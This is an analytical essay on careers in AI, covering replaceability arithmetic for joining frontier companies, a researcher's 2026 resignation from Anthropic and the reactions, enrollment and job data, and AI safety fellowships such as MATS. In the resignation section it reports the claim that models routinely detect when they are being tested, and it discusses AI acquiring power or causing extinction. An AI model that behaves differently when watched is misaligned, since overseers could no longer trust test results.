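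We can measure these effects in hours of safety margin, the time between when researchers learn to control a new kind of model and when that model arrives. To use invented numbers, suppose each year of a careful capabilities researcher's work makes the model arrive seven hours sooner, but also moves the safety research forward by one hour because the researcher notices problems that others miss. The margin shrinks by six hours, so y is −6. The likely replacement would make the model arrive just as early and do nothing for safety, so r is −7.

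| Job and recruit | y | r | h | Effect of joining (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities, careful | −6 | −7 | 0% | +1 |
| Capabilities, careful | −6 | −7 | 10% | +0.3 |
| Capabilities, careful | −6 | −7 | 25% | −0.75 |
| Capabilities, careful and brilliant | −10 | −7 | 0% | −3 |
| Safety, better than the replacement | +5 | +3 | 0% | +2 |
| Safety, better than the replacement | +5 | +3 | 50% | +3.5 |
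| Safety, worse than the replacement | +3 | +5 | 0% | −2 |

If the company is certain to fill the job anyway, the careful capabilities researcher does some good overall by joining, even though the work itself is harmful. Joining does harm overall if the chance that the job would stay empty is above one in seven, or if the recruit is much better at the work than the replacement. The brilliant researcher in the fourth row does twice as much for safety as the careful one but brings the model forward by 12 hours, so "someone else would do it" is a poor excuse for unusually talented people.

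If a safety job would probably go unfilled otherwise, that is a reason to take it. The main risk is taking the place of a better candidate.

The first row understates the effect of becoming a capabilities researcher, because the person who would otherwise have been hired does not leave the field. They may take a job at another frontier company that a third person would have had, and so on. The industry may end up with one more researcher, even though every individual job would have been filled anyway. The effect therefore depends on how much one more willing person increases employment across the industry.

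In a simple model of a labor market, that share is d / (d + s). When pay falls by 1%, companies hire d% more researchers and s% of researchers leave for other work. If d is 1 and s is 0.5, each new recruit adds two-thirds of a researcher to the industry, and the careful capabilities researcher reduces the margin by 3.7 hours. For joining to do good, s would have to be more than six times d. That seems unlikely, since these researchers have rare skills and few other jobs pay as well. But d could be small if companies are short of computing power rather than people.

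A job must also be better than the recruit's alternatives. If the recruit could add three hours of margin by working for an independent evaluator, the safety job that adds two hours is the worse choice.

Anthropic's founders apply the same argument to a whole company. Amodei believes the company could reduce overall risk "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist". That is plausible if Anthropic took customers and researchers from less careful companies, but less so if it mainly gave them another strong rival to keep up with. Amodei thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy.

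### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven Twitter posts that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining for three years, mostly at OpenAI, so he was resigning from capabilities research rather than a safety team.

He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and both were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build self-improving superintelligence. He expects AI systems that can hack anything and acquire real power. He reported that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who take care to sound sensible in the press express fear in private.

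Coxon then asked why such people keep building it. He thinks many at OpenAI have not fully grasped the stakes. He thinks people at Anthropic have, but believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they must build it first. He calls this a "hubristic gamble" that nobody should launch from a private company's Slack. In his view, rushing to solve alignment would make sense only if people were extraordinarily confident that there was no better way.

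Coxon believes there is one. He thinks the attack on Hugging Face has made an agreement between American companies more feasible, though preventing a global race may require a temporary ban on making models more capable. In his last post, he asks researchers whether they will keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions. Nolan describes this as a call for others to follow Coxon's lead, but an employee can call for different conditions without resigning.

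Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that its shares vest after six, so he left with none. He kept his OpenAI shares, which could give him a reason to damage a competitor, but he criticized both companies and raised the possibility of a ban that would hurt both. Giving up the Anthropic shares is good evidence that he was sincere, though he could still be wrong about AI.

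He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He still claims the company is not acting responsibly, but his complaint is mainly about the race itself, which he expects to force companies to skip steps in overseeing their models. He added that models now routinely detect when people are testing them, which makes good test results less reassuring.

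Some critics tried to dismiss Coxon as a newcomer. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reproduces a reply from the political scientist Ian Bremmer, who was surprised that Coxon could be so sure "after six weeks on the job". By Coxon's account it was four months at Anthropic, and Bremmer's figure also leaves out more than two years at OpenAI. Four months is still a short time to judge a company's culture, so the replies from people who had been there longer matter more.

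### How colleagues and Amodei responded

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied less than 90 minutes later that "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) describes further warnings from staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

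These replies confirm that some senior people at the companies believe what Coxon said they believe. They do not show how many do, because employees who thought he was exaggerating had little reason to argue with him in public.

Anthropic's official statement said the company had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went much further. Four days after the posts, he called on the industry to give safety measures time to catch up (PBS News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time*, 2026). The next day, he said that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026). He also told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

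In *I Agree With Jacob*, the software blogger paddo (2026) thinks this agreement did not require Amodei to give anything up. Coxon suggested that a temporary ban might be necessary, while Amodei asked only for pacing. Coxon did not want a private company to decide whether to take the gamble, and paddo complains that Amodei still lets Anthropic set its own pace.

This is a fair description of what Anthropic did that week, but Amodei also wants laws that would limit Anthropic's pace along with everyone else's. The two men disagree mainly about what Anthropic should do until such laws exist. Amodei thinks it should keep building, while Coxon was no longer willing to help.

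It is unclear whether the resignation caused Amodei's essay, since he had other reasons to write it.

### Criticism of the timeline

In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) defends Coxon against personal attacks but rejects the prospect of extinction by 2030. He trusts Coxon's account of what people at the companies think, but he does not think that training models makes anyone an expert on how the world works or how a war between people and machines would go. He argues that even if a superintelligent system wanted to take over, somebody would still have to explain how it would kill every human being, and he has never seen a convincing explanation.

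This is a reasonable objection to predictions that extinction will come soon, but a weaker argument against slowing down. A delay could still be worthwhile if it prevented a disaster far short of extinction.

Marcus also thinks a decade of such warnings has made frontier companies richer, because investors give them billions more each time someone says AI could kill everyone. If Marcus is right, Coxon may have helped the companies he attacked. But the companies' fast revenue growth would attract investors even without any talk of extinction.

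Some coverage overstated Coxon's claim. The physicist Edwar Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, points out that Coxon reported a belief that AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade. A forecast that it will do so needs separate arguments that dangerous systems will exist by then, that companies will deploy them, that the systems will defeat the safeguards, and that they will kill everyone. Evidence for the first of these, such as a successful cyberattack, does little to support the last.

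Hubinger's figure does not support the 2030 date either, because "within the next decade" runs until 2036. Nolan compares Hubinger's estimate to the 10% median for losing control of AI in AI Impacts' 2022 survey, but that question had no time limit, so Hubinger expects at least as much risk in ten years as the median researcher expected over the entire future.

### Earlier departures

Other researchers had resigned with similar warnings, and some of them were much more senior.

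| Person | Left | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Google, May 2023 | Warned publicly about AI's risks |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, April 2024 | Founded the AI Futures Project |
| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI, May 2024 | Co-founded Safe Superintelligence, a rival AI company |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Joined Anthropic to work on alignment |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | Turned to poetry |
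| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | Said he was leaving the industry |

Leike had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, and he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Within weeks he was doing similar work at Anthropic. His move fits Amodei's idea of a "Race to the Top", because OpenAI lost a leading safety researcher to a company he considered more careful. The move did not slow the industry as a whole, and Sutskever's departure may even have sped it up by adding another company that wants to build superintelligence. Someone who resigns over safety does not necessarily want AI research to slow down.

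Sharma's resignation letter is weak evidence that Anthropic was being reckless. According to The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises*, he made no specific accusations against the company, and he warned of "a whole series of interconnected crises" of which AI was only one.

Coxon's first post had 169 million views by September 13, compared with about six million for Leike's and one million for Sharma's. paddo attributes this to people still working at Anthropic confirming what Coxon said. Lichtenberg thinks the audience had changed too, since by then most Americans opposed new data centers near their homes. He warns that a claim can seem more plausible simply because people repeat it, so the size of Coxon's audience does not make him more credible than Hinton or Leike.

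Politicians responded within about two days. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister proposed an international treaty on superintelligence. Anthropic could presumably replace Coxon with another pretraining researcher, so almost all of his influence came from what he said as he left. His case is a poor guide for someone deciding whether to resign today, because most employees who quit get no public attention, and even Leike, who was better known, reached less than a twentieth as many people.

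### Whether more people are leaving

Six well-known departures in three and a half years do not show a trend. If 500 people left a company of 5,000 each year, newspapers might write about one of them. A second story the following year could mean that more people were worried, or only that journalists had become more interested in AI.

Figures on how long employees stay are a better guide. In 2025, SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, estimated that 80% of Anthropic's early employees were still there two years after joining, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. These figures are old and don't show why people left. OpenAI's lower rate could reflect worries about safety or better offers elsewhere.

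In August 2024, Kokotajlo told Fortune that the number of people working on AGI safety at OpenAI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. That would be a large loss for safety work at the company, but it is a former employee's estimate, and at least some of those who left continued to work on safety elsewhere.

To find out whether concern about speed is driving people away, researchers would need each company's yearly departures from safety and capabilities teams, with the reasons people gave and where they went. Even without that data, worried employees clearly often stay, since more than 1,100 of them signed the July statement on pacing without resigning.

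### Those who stay and those who want more speed

Hubinger stays at Anthropic and believes it is trying its best, though he thinks it has no plan for aligning superintelligence. Marks says companies keep building a technology their own staff fear because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who also wants companies to slow down, says another reason is that researchers may need more powerful AI to make later AI safe.

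*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the race between AI companies as a trap in which everyone sees the danger and nobody believes they can stop alone. That describes a chief executive's position better than an employee's, because one researcher who leaves does not hand the lead to a competitor. Unlike a company, an employee can also move to safety work, an independent evaluator or a government and still work on AI.

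Hubinger's position is easier to defend than a capabilities researcher's would be. If he left, Anthropic would still build its models, and his replacement might be less willing to admit publicly that the company has no plan. His reply to Coxon is some evidence that an employee can stay and still speak frankly, though a junior employee might find it harder.

Other people join because they want AI to arrive sooner. Amodei, for example, left biology believing that AI would become the best way to speed up medical research. The most extreme accelerationist case for joining assumes that AI would prevent all deaths. About 7,000 people die each hour, so a researcher who brought such AI forward by seven hours would save about 50,000 lives, far more than almost any doctor. Like the benefits argument in general, this leaves out any danger that the faster work adds.

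Nobody knows how many employees have this motive. Field's survey included too few people from industry to tell, and many employees may simply want interesting work and a high salary.

### Career advice

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that helps people choose careers that do good, evaluates jobs at frontier AI companies case by case. It considers some of them, especially in safety and security, among the most promising ways to reduce the risks from AI, but warns that capabilities research may do serious harm. This is consistent with reasoning about replaceability, in which the type of work matters more than the company.

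Its critics think this underestimates what a company gains from every good employee. In 2024 the software developer Raymond Arnold called on 80,000 Hours to remove OpenAI from its job board altogether. He argued that OpenAI no longer deserved the benefit of the doubt because of how it had treated departing staff and because it had broken promises on safety. 80,000 Hours continued to list safety and security jobs there, arguing that somebody needs to do that work at a company building such powerful systems.

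Each position could be right about some jobs. A security engineer who keeps thieves from copying a dangerous model does useful work even at a reckless company. A safety researcher whose managers ignore every finding may do little except improve the company's image. Applicants cannot easily tell from a job advertisement which kind of job they would have, but they can ask current and former staff whether the team gets the computing power it was promised, whether it can publish unwelcome results, and when it last changed a company decision.

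Someone who still wants to join can limit the influence of pay and loyalty by writing down in advance what would make them leave and giving the list to a friend outside the industry. The list is easiest to write before their first shares vest, and might include a broken safety commitment or a transfer from safety to capabilities research.

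## Career choices of computer science students and new researchers

Most people choose a degree, a research subject and often a training program before they decide whether to join a frontier AI company. Their views about AI can affect each choice.

### Enrollment in computer science

Fewer American students are studying computer science. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) shows that computing enrollment fell 12.4% from a year earlier at four-year colleges and 10.4% in graduate programs. Total college enrollment hardly changed, and enrollment in health subjects rose 6.2% at four-year colleges. *As Headwinds Abound, College Enrollment Ticked Up This Fall* had already reported a preliminary 7.7% drop in computing undergraduates at four-year colleges in fall 2025. Together, the two declines at four-year colleges imply a drop of about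 19% in two years.

The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, which asks university departments for their numbers, separates students who are starting from those who are finishing.

| Computer science degree | New students, 2025 compared with 2024 | Degrees awarded, 2025 compared with 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | −12.9% | +12.8% |
| Master's | −10.3% | −2.8% |
| Doctorate | −15.0% | +16.1% |

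Computer science graduates of 2025 chose their subject in the early 2020s, when it looked like a safe route to a good job. Record numbers of them are now looking for work, which may discourage some students from studying computer science.

Some students have switched to related subjects. The Computing Research Association found that the number of new bachelor's students across all computing fields rose by 1.2%. The National Student Clearinghouse reports that nearly 80,000 students were taking data science or data analytics by fall 2025, and Morris, writing for Georgetown University, notes that some students now choose degrees in AI itself. A student who moves from computer science to AI adds to the decline in computer science but is not avoiding AI.

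Graduate enrollment has fallen for other reasons too. *New, Full-Time Enrollees in Science, Health Grad Programs Dropped 10% Last Year* (Quinn, 2026) describes a similar decline across American science, engineering and health programs, which means much of the decline cannot be specific to computing. The Computing Research Association lists visa and immigration problems among the likely causes of the fall in master's students.

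Interest in computing doctorates has grown. Between 2022 and 2025, applications to computing PhD programs rose by 88% among international students and 44% among domestic ones, according to the Computing Research Association. The number of new computer science doctoral students then fell by 15%. Although each person may be applying to more universities, a fall after such a large rise in applications suggests a shortage of places or visas more than a loss of interest.

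### Jobs for new graduates

The evidence on whether AI is taking graduates' jobs is mixed. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) examined payroll records for millions of American workers through June 2026 and found no widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

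Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. Some of the trends began before generative AI, and the pattern weakens when they take education into account.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant increase in recent graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026, when new graduates enter the job market. This held in comparisons with earlier summers, older graduates, and young workers without a degree. Counting graduates who wanted a job but were not actively searching did not change the result.

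Both findings could be right. When a graduate can't find a programming job and works in a shop instead, employment in programming falls without unemployment rising.

Computer science graduates have an unusual combination of high unemployment and good jobs. Techstrong.it reproduces figures from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York for 2024:

| Recent graduates | Unemployed | In jobs that do not need a degree | Median early-career pay |
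|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 7.0% | 19.1% | $87,000 |
| Philosophy | 5.1% | 47.1% | $52,000 |
| All subjects | 4.2% | 39.4% | $58,000 |

If the second column covers graduates who have jobs, about 75% of computer science graduates in the labor force had work that required a degree, compared with about 58% of all graduates. Philosophy's lower unemployment rate is no reason to expect a better career from it. The unemployment rates also have very wide margins of error because the samples for individual subjects are small, according to the Economic Innovation Group's *A viral chart on recent graduate unemployment is misleading*.

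In 2026, employers expected to hire 5.6% more new graduates than the year before, according to NACE's *Employers Expect to Hire 5.6% More New College Graduates This Year*, and Fortune (2026) reported a projected starting salary of $81,535 in computer science. Turning away from the subject looks like an overreaction on these figures, but they are a poor guide to the job market of 2030 if AI keeps improving at its recent pace, and that is when a student who starts a four-year degree now will look for work.

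### Fear of replacement and fear of catastrophe

Fear of being replaced by AI and fear that AI is dangerous can lead students to opposite career choices, though news reports often treat the two as one anxiety. A student who expects AI to write all software has a reason to study nursing instead, while one who expects AI to threaten humanity within a few years may have a reason to study machine learning immediately, or to leave university and start work on safety.

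Surveys provide better evidence of the first fear. Hakia's *Computer Science Enrollment Drops 15%* cites a 2026 survey by the careers site Handshake in which 64% of pessimistic computer science majors named generative AI as a factor in their outlook. Hakia does not give the sample size or the question's wording. The 64% also covers only pessimistic students, so if half of all computer science majors were pessimistic, 32% of all majors would be pessimistic partly because of AI.

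Slashdot's *Is AI Really to Blame for High Unemployment Among Recent Graduates?* (2026) reports an April 2026 ZipRecruiter survey in which 47% of recent graduates said AI had already affected hiring in their field. Graduates know how hard their search has been, but they seldom learn why an employer turned them down. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) includes an interview with Irene Chang, an engineering graduate who had sent about 450 applications and had no offers after about 19 interviews. AI might have made her search harder, but so might the record number of graduates applying for the same jobs.

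In a 2024 survey of 326 Harvard undergraduates, half were concerned that AI would hurt their job prospects, and 40% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The two groups probably overlap, and Harvard students are not typical. The survey does not show how many students changed their plans because of either concern.

Enrollment figures do not record why students choose a degree, so they cannot separate worries about jobs from fear of extinction by AI. Job worries fit the timing best, because layoffs at technology companies were in the news well before the warnings of September 2026. A student who feared extinction would also gain little by changing to a health degree.

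### Leaving university early

A few students have left university because they think little time remains. Forbes reported in 2025 that Alice Blair had left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology because she feared that AI might kill her before she graduated. She went to work for the Center for AI Safety. Adam Kaufman left Harvard for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems.

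Other students leave to start companies. Brendan Foody, Adarsh Hiremath and Surya Midha dropped out of Georgetown and Harvard to run Mercor, which recruits experts to help train AI models. Students were leaving university to found companies long before the AI boom, so their choice does not show that they expected the opportunity to disappear. These cases are also too few to show a trend.

The safety researcher and the founder face similar arithmetic. Suppose their work is useful only for the next T years, after which AI can do it or the market has settled. A student with two years of university left can do T years of work by leaving now or T − 2 years by finishing first. If finishing makes each later year g times as productive, it is the better choice when

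g × (T − 2) > T

If T is three years, the degree must triple the student's productivity, which is hardly plausible. If T is ten years, a 25% improvement is enough.

Uncertainty about T favors finishing the degree. A student who thinks T is equally likely to be three or 20 can expect 11.5 years of work by leaving and 9.5 by staying, so the degree needs to make each year of work only about 21% more valuable. A safety advocate could answer that a year of work matters more if time turns out to be short, because fewer people will have done anything by then. But a student who leaves and is wrong about AI may have to look for an ordinary job without a degree. Taking a leave of absence reduces that risk, since the student can return.

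A doctorate makes the problem harder because it usually takes at least five years. Someone who started one in 2026 and shares the AI Futures Project's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would expect to become obsolete as a researcher years before graduating.

### From a doctorate to a first job

AI is the most common research specialty among new computing PhDs in North America. Of the 2025 graduates from American universities whose type of employment the Computing Research Association could establish, 61.7% went into industry, 32.2% stayed in academia and 2.9% went to government. Among departments that reported every year, industry's share fell to 54.8% in 2024 and recovered to 61.4% in 2025.

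Most of these employers are not frontier AI companies, so the shift to industry is weak evidence of graduates' views on the pace of AI development. It does affect independent study of AI, because if fewer young researchers stay in universities, fewer people will be able to judge AI companies' claims without working for them. Departments that reported every year lost professors at every rank in 2025, including 6.6% of their assistant professors. The company and academic researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed already had different views of self-improving AI.

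### Training for safety research

Many universities have student groups that run introductory courses on AI safety. Their members can then apply for a fellowship, join an academic group such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, or work for a government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

The best-documented fellowship is MATS, a nonprofit program that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors for 10 to 12 weeks. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 program and about 120, or one in 18, received offers, according to *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the process. A language model screened the first applications and helped score the rest. About 600 applicants reached the last stage, where mentors ranked those who had applied to work with them.

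Rejection is weak evidence that someone would be bad at the work. *MATS fellow selection* finds that applications explain at most about a quarter of the variation in how mentors later rate fellows. Scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in but not who did well. Weak coders rarely got in, so this shows only that the test did little to distinguish among the people MATS accepted, not that coding ability is useless.

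MATS may also matter because of the people its fellows meet. *Where do MATS alumni go?* reports a 2025 survey of 123 alumni. When asked how the program had helped them, 32 named research or technical skills, 30 named a stronger resume and 24 named professional connections. Alumni chose whether to reply, and those who did were probably more successful than average.

AI safety and governance fellowships mostly draw newcomers. Among 647 current and former fellows from nine programs, only 12.4% had completed another such fellowship first.

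People whom MATS rejects have few similar alternatives. Ryan Kidd, its co-director, says the best option for many is a computer science PhD or an ordinary technology job. But computer science departments took on fewer new doctoral students in 2025 than in 2024, and an ordinary job may lead people away from AI safety.

### Where the fellows go

MATS has trained more than 700 people since 2021. It reports in *We build the field of AI safety* that 79% of them now work in AI safety and security and that 10% have founded an organization in the field. MATS has an interest in reporting a high figure, and "AI safety and security" includes safety teams at the frontier companies.

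Nobody has a reliable count of how many alumni work at frontier AI companies. *Where do MATS alumni go?* gives shares of between 50% and 100% for different groups of fellows, which is far too high to be consistent with other counts. A rough estimate for the nine fellowships is that about 30 people, or 4.5%, work at frontier companies outside the safety teams. Another estimate, for MATS alone, is that one alumnus works in capabilities research for every eight in safety, which would put about 10% in capabilities if 79% are in safety.

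Defenders of these programs argue that even a poor ratio of safety to capabilities recruits would help, because safety research is a much smaller field. Suppose there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a program adds 500 people to each group. Capabilities research grows by 5% and safety research by 50%.

Safety and capabilities work overlap, so some safety recruits may also speed up capabilities, which makes the trade less clearly good. The defenders' argument is stronger for graduates who test models for dangerous behavior than for those who make products follow instructions.

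### The size of the field

Estimates of the number of people working on AI safety range from about 1,100 to 4,000. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts about 600 full-time technical workers and 500 in areas such as policy, up from about 400 in total in 2022. Kidd estimates 2,000 to 4,000.

The lower count is probably too low. It comes from a list of known organizations, with staff numbers estimated from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. It lists 30 technical safety staff at Google DeepMind, while a reader put the number above 40. It also misses people who do safety work part of the time. Another reader noticed that the estimates for earlier years had all risen since the previous edition, and inferred that the true numbers might be 50% to 100% higher than the new estimates. That would bring the total to between 1,650 and 2,200, close to the bottom of Kidd's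 range.

Government bodies employ a larger share of the field than their share of new PhDs suggests. The analysis lists 75 people at the UK's AI Security Institute, 50 at the European AI Office and 10 at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Most academic groups on the list have 15 people or fewer.

There is no equally careful count of capabilities researchers. MATS puts safety's share at 3% in frontier AI, 10% in nuclear energy, and 50% in pharmaceuticals, and concludes that the AI safety field should be more than ten times larger. The pharmaceutical comparison supports that conclusion, but matching nuclear energy would take only three or four times as many people. The comparison also depends on what counts as safety work, since much of a drug company's testing checks whether the drug works.

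Growth rates may be more informative. According to the analysis, technical safety staff have grown by about 21% a year, and a reader estimated 30% to 40% for capabilities research. At 21% and 35%, the number of safety researchers per capabilities researcher would halve in about six years. Safety research would still be growing quickly, but advocates who want it to catch up before AI becomes much more powerful would see it fall further behind.

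### Start-ups and open models

People who want AI to advance faster have no exact equivalent of MATS, but they have more money available. Since 2022, Y Combinator, whose president sympathizes with effective accelerationism, has offered $500,000 to each start-up it accepts. Andreessen's firm, a16z, invests in AI companies and has given grants to developers of open-source AI.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, offer a cheaper way to enter the field. A student can rent a few chips, adapt a model and publish the result without asking a frontier company for access or a job. This appeals to accelerationists who fear that a few companies will control AI. A popular model can also attract investors.

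These routes do not belong to one camp. Safety researchers also use open-weight models because they can inspect their inner workings, and MATS now has a track for founders. Many people who start AI companies have no strong opinion about the pace of the field. But investors mainly ask how fast a company can grow, while reviewers for safety fellowships ask how an applicant's work would reduce risk, and each route attracts people who like answering the question it involves.

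### How workplaces could sharpen the divide

Suppose 200 graduates are evenly split between wanting faster and slower AI development, and two employers hire 100 each. If 70% of each group choose the employer whose staff mostly agree with them, each employer starts with 70 people in the majority and 30 in the minority. If 20% of the minority and 5% of the majority then leave each year, and nobody replaces them, the minority falls from 30% to about 20% of the staff after three years.

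Nobody in this example has changed their mind, but people hear more agreement at work and may wrongly conclude that most informed people share their view. The divide widens only if hearing that agreement makes them more extreme or more certain.

There is some direct evidence of sorting on the safety side. MATS scores applicants partly on their "theory of change" (how they think their work would do good), and *MATS fellow selection* calls this an effective screen that takes few resources. It also finds that references from AI safety organizations help applicants the most. A safety program has good reasons to prefer people who share its purpose and have done similar work, but these preferences favor people already in the same network.

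There is much less evidence on the other side. Field's survey included too few people from industry to show whether they favor faster AI development more than academics do. In the AI Impacts survey, the two groups gave matching estimates of extinction risk, which is evidence against a strong general divide between them.

Frontier companies employ people from both camps, including many who signed the July letter on pacing. A safety researcher there may hear more disagreement than one at a small nonprofit.

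None of these surveys followed the same people over time, so they cannot show whether workplaces change people's views or only attract people who already share the views common there. MATS could test this with its own applicants. It put about 63 people on the waiting list in summer 2026, and those who never got a place were probably similar to the fellows who narrowly did. If MATS had asked both groups about AI's pace when they applied and again a year later, a growing difference between their answers would suggest that the program changes minds. It would not show whether the fellows had learned something true about AI or had come to agree with the people around them.
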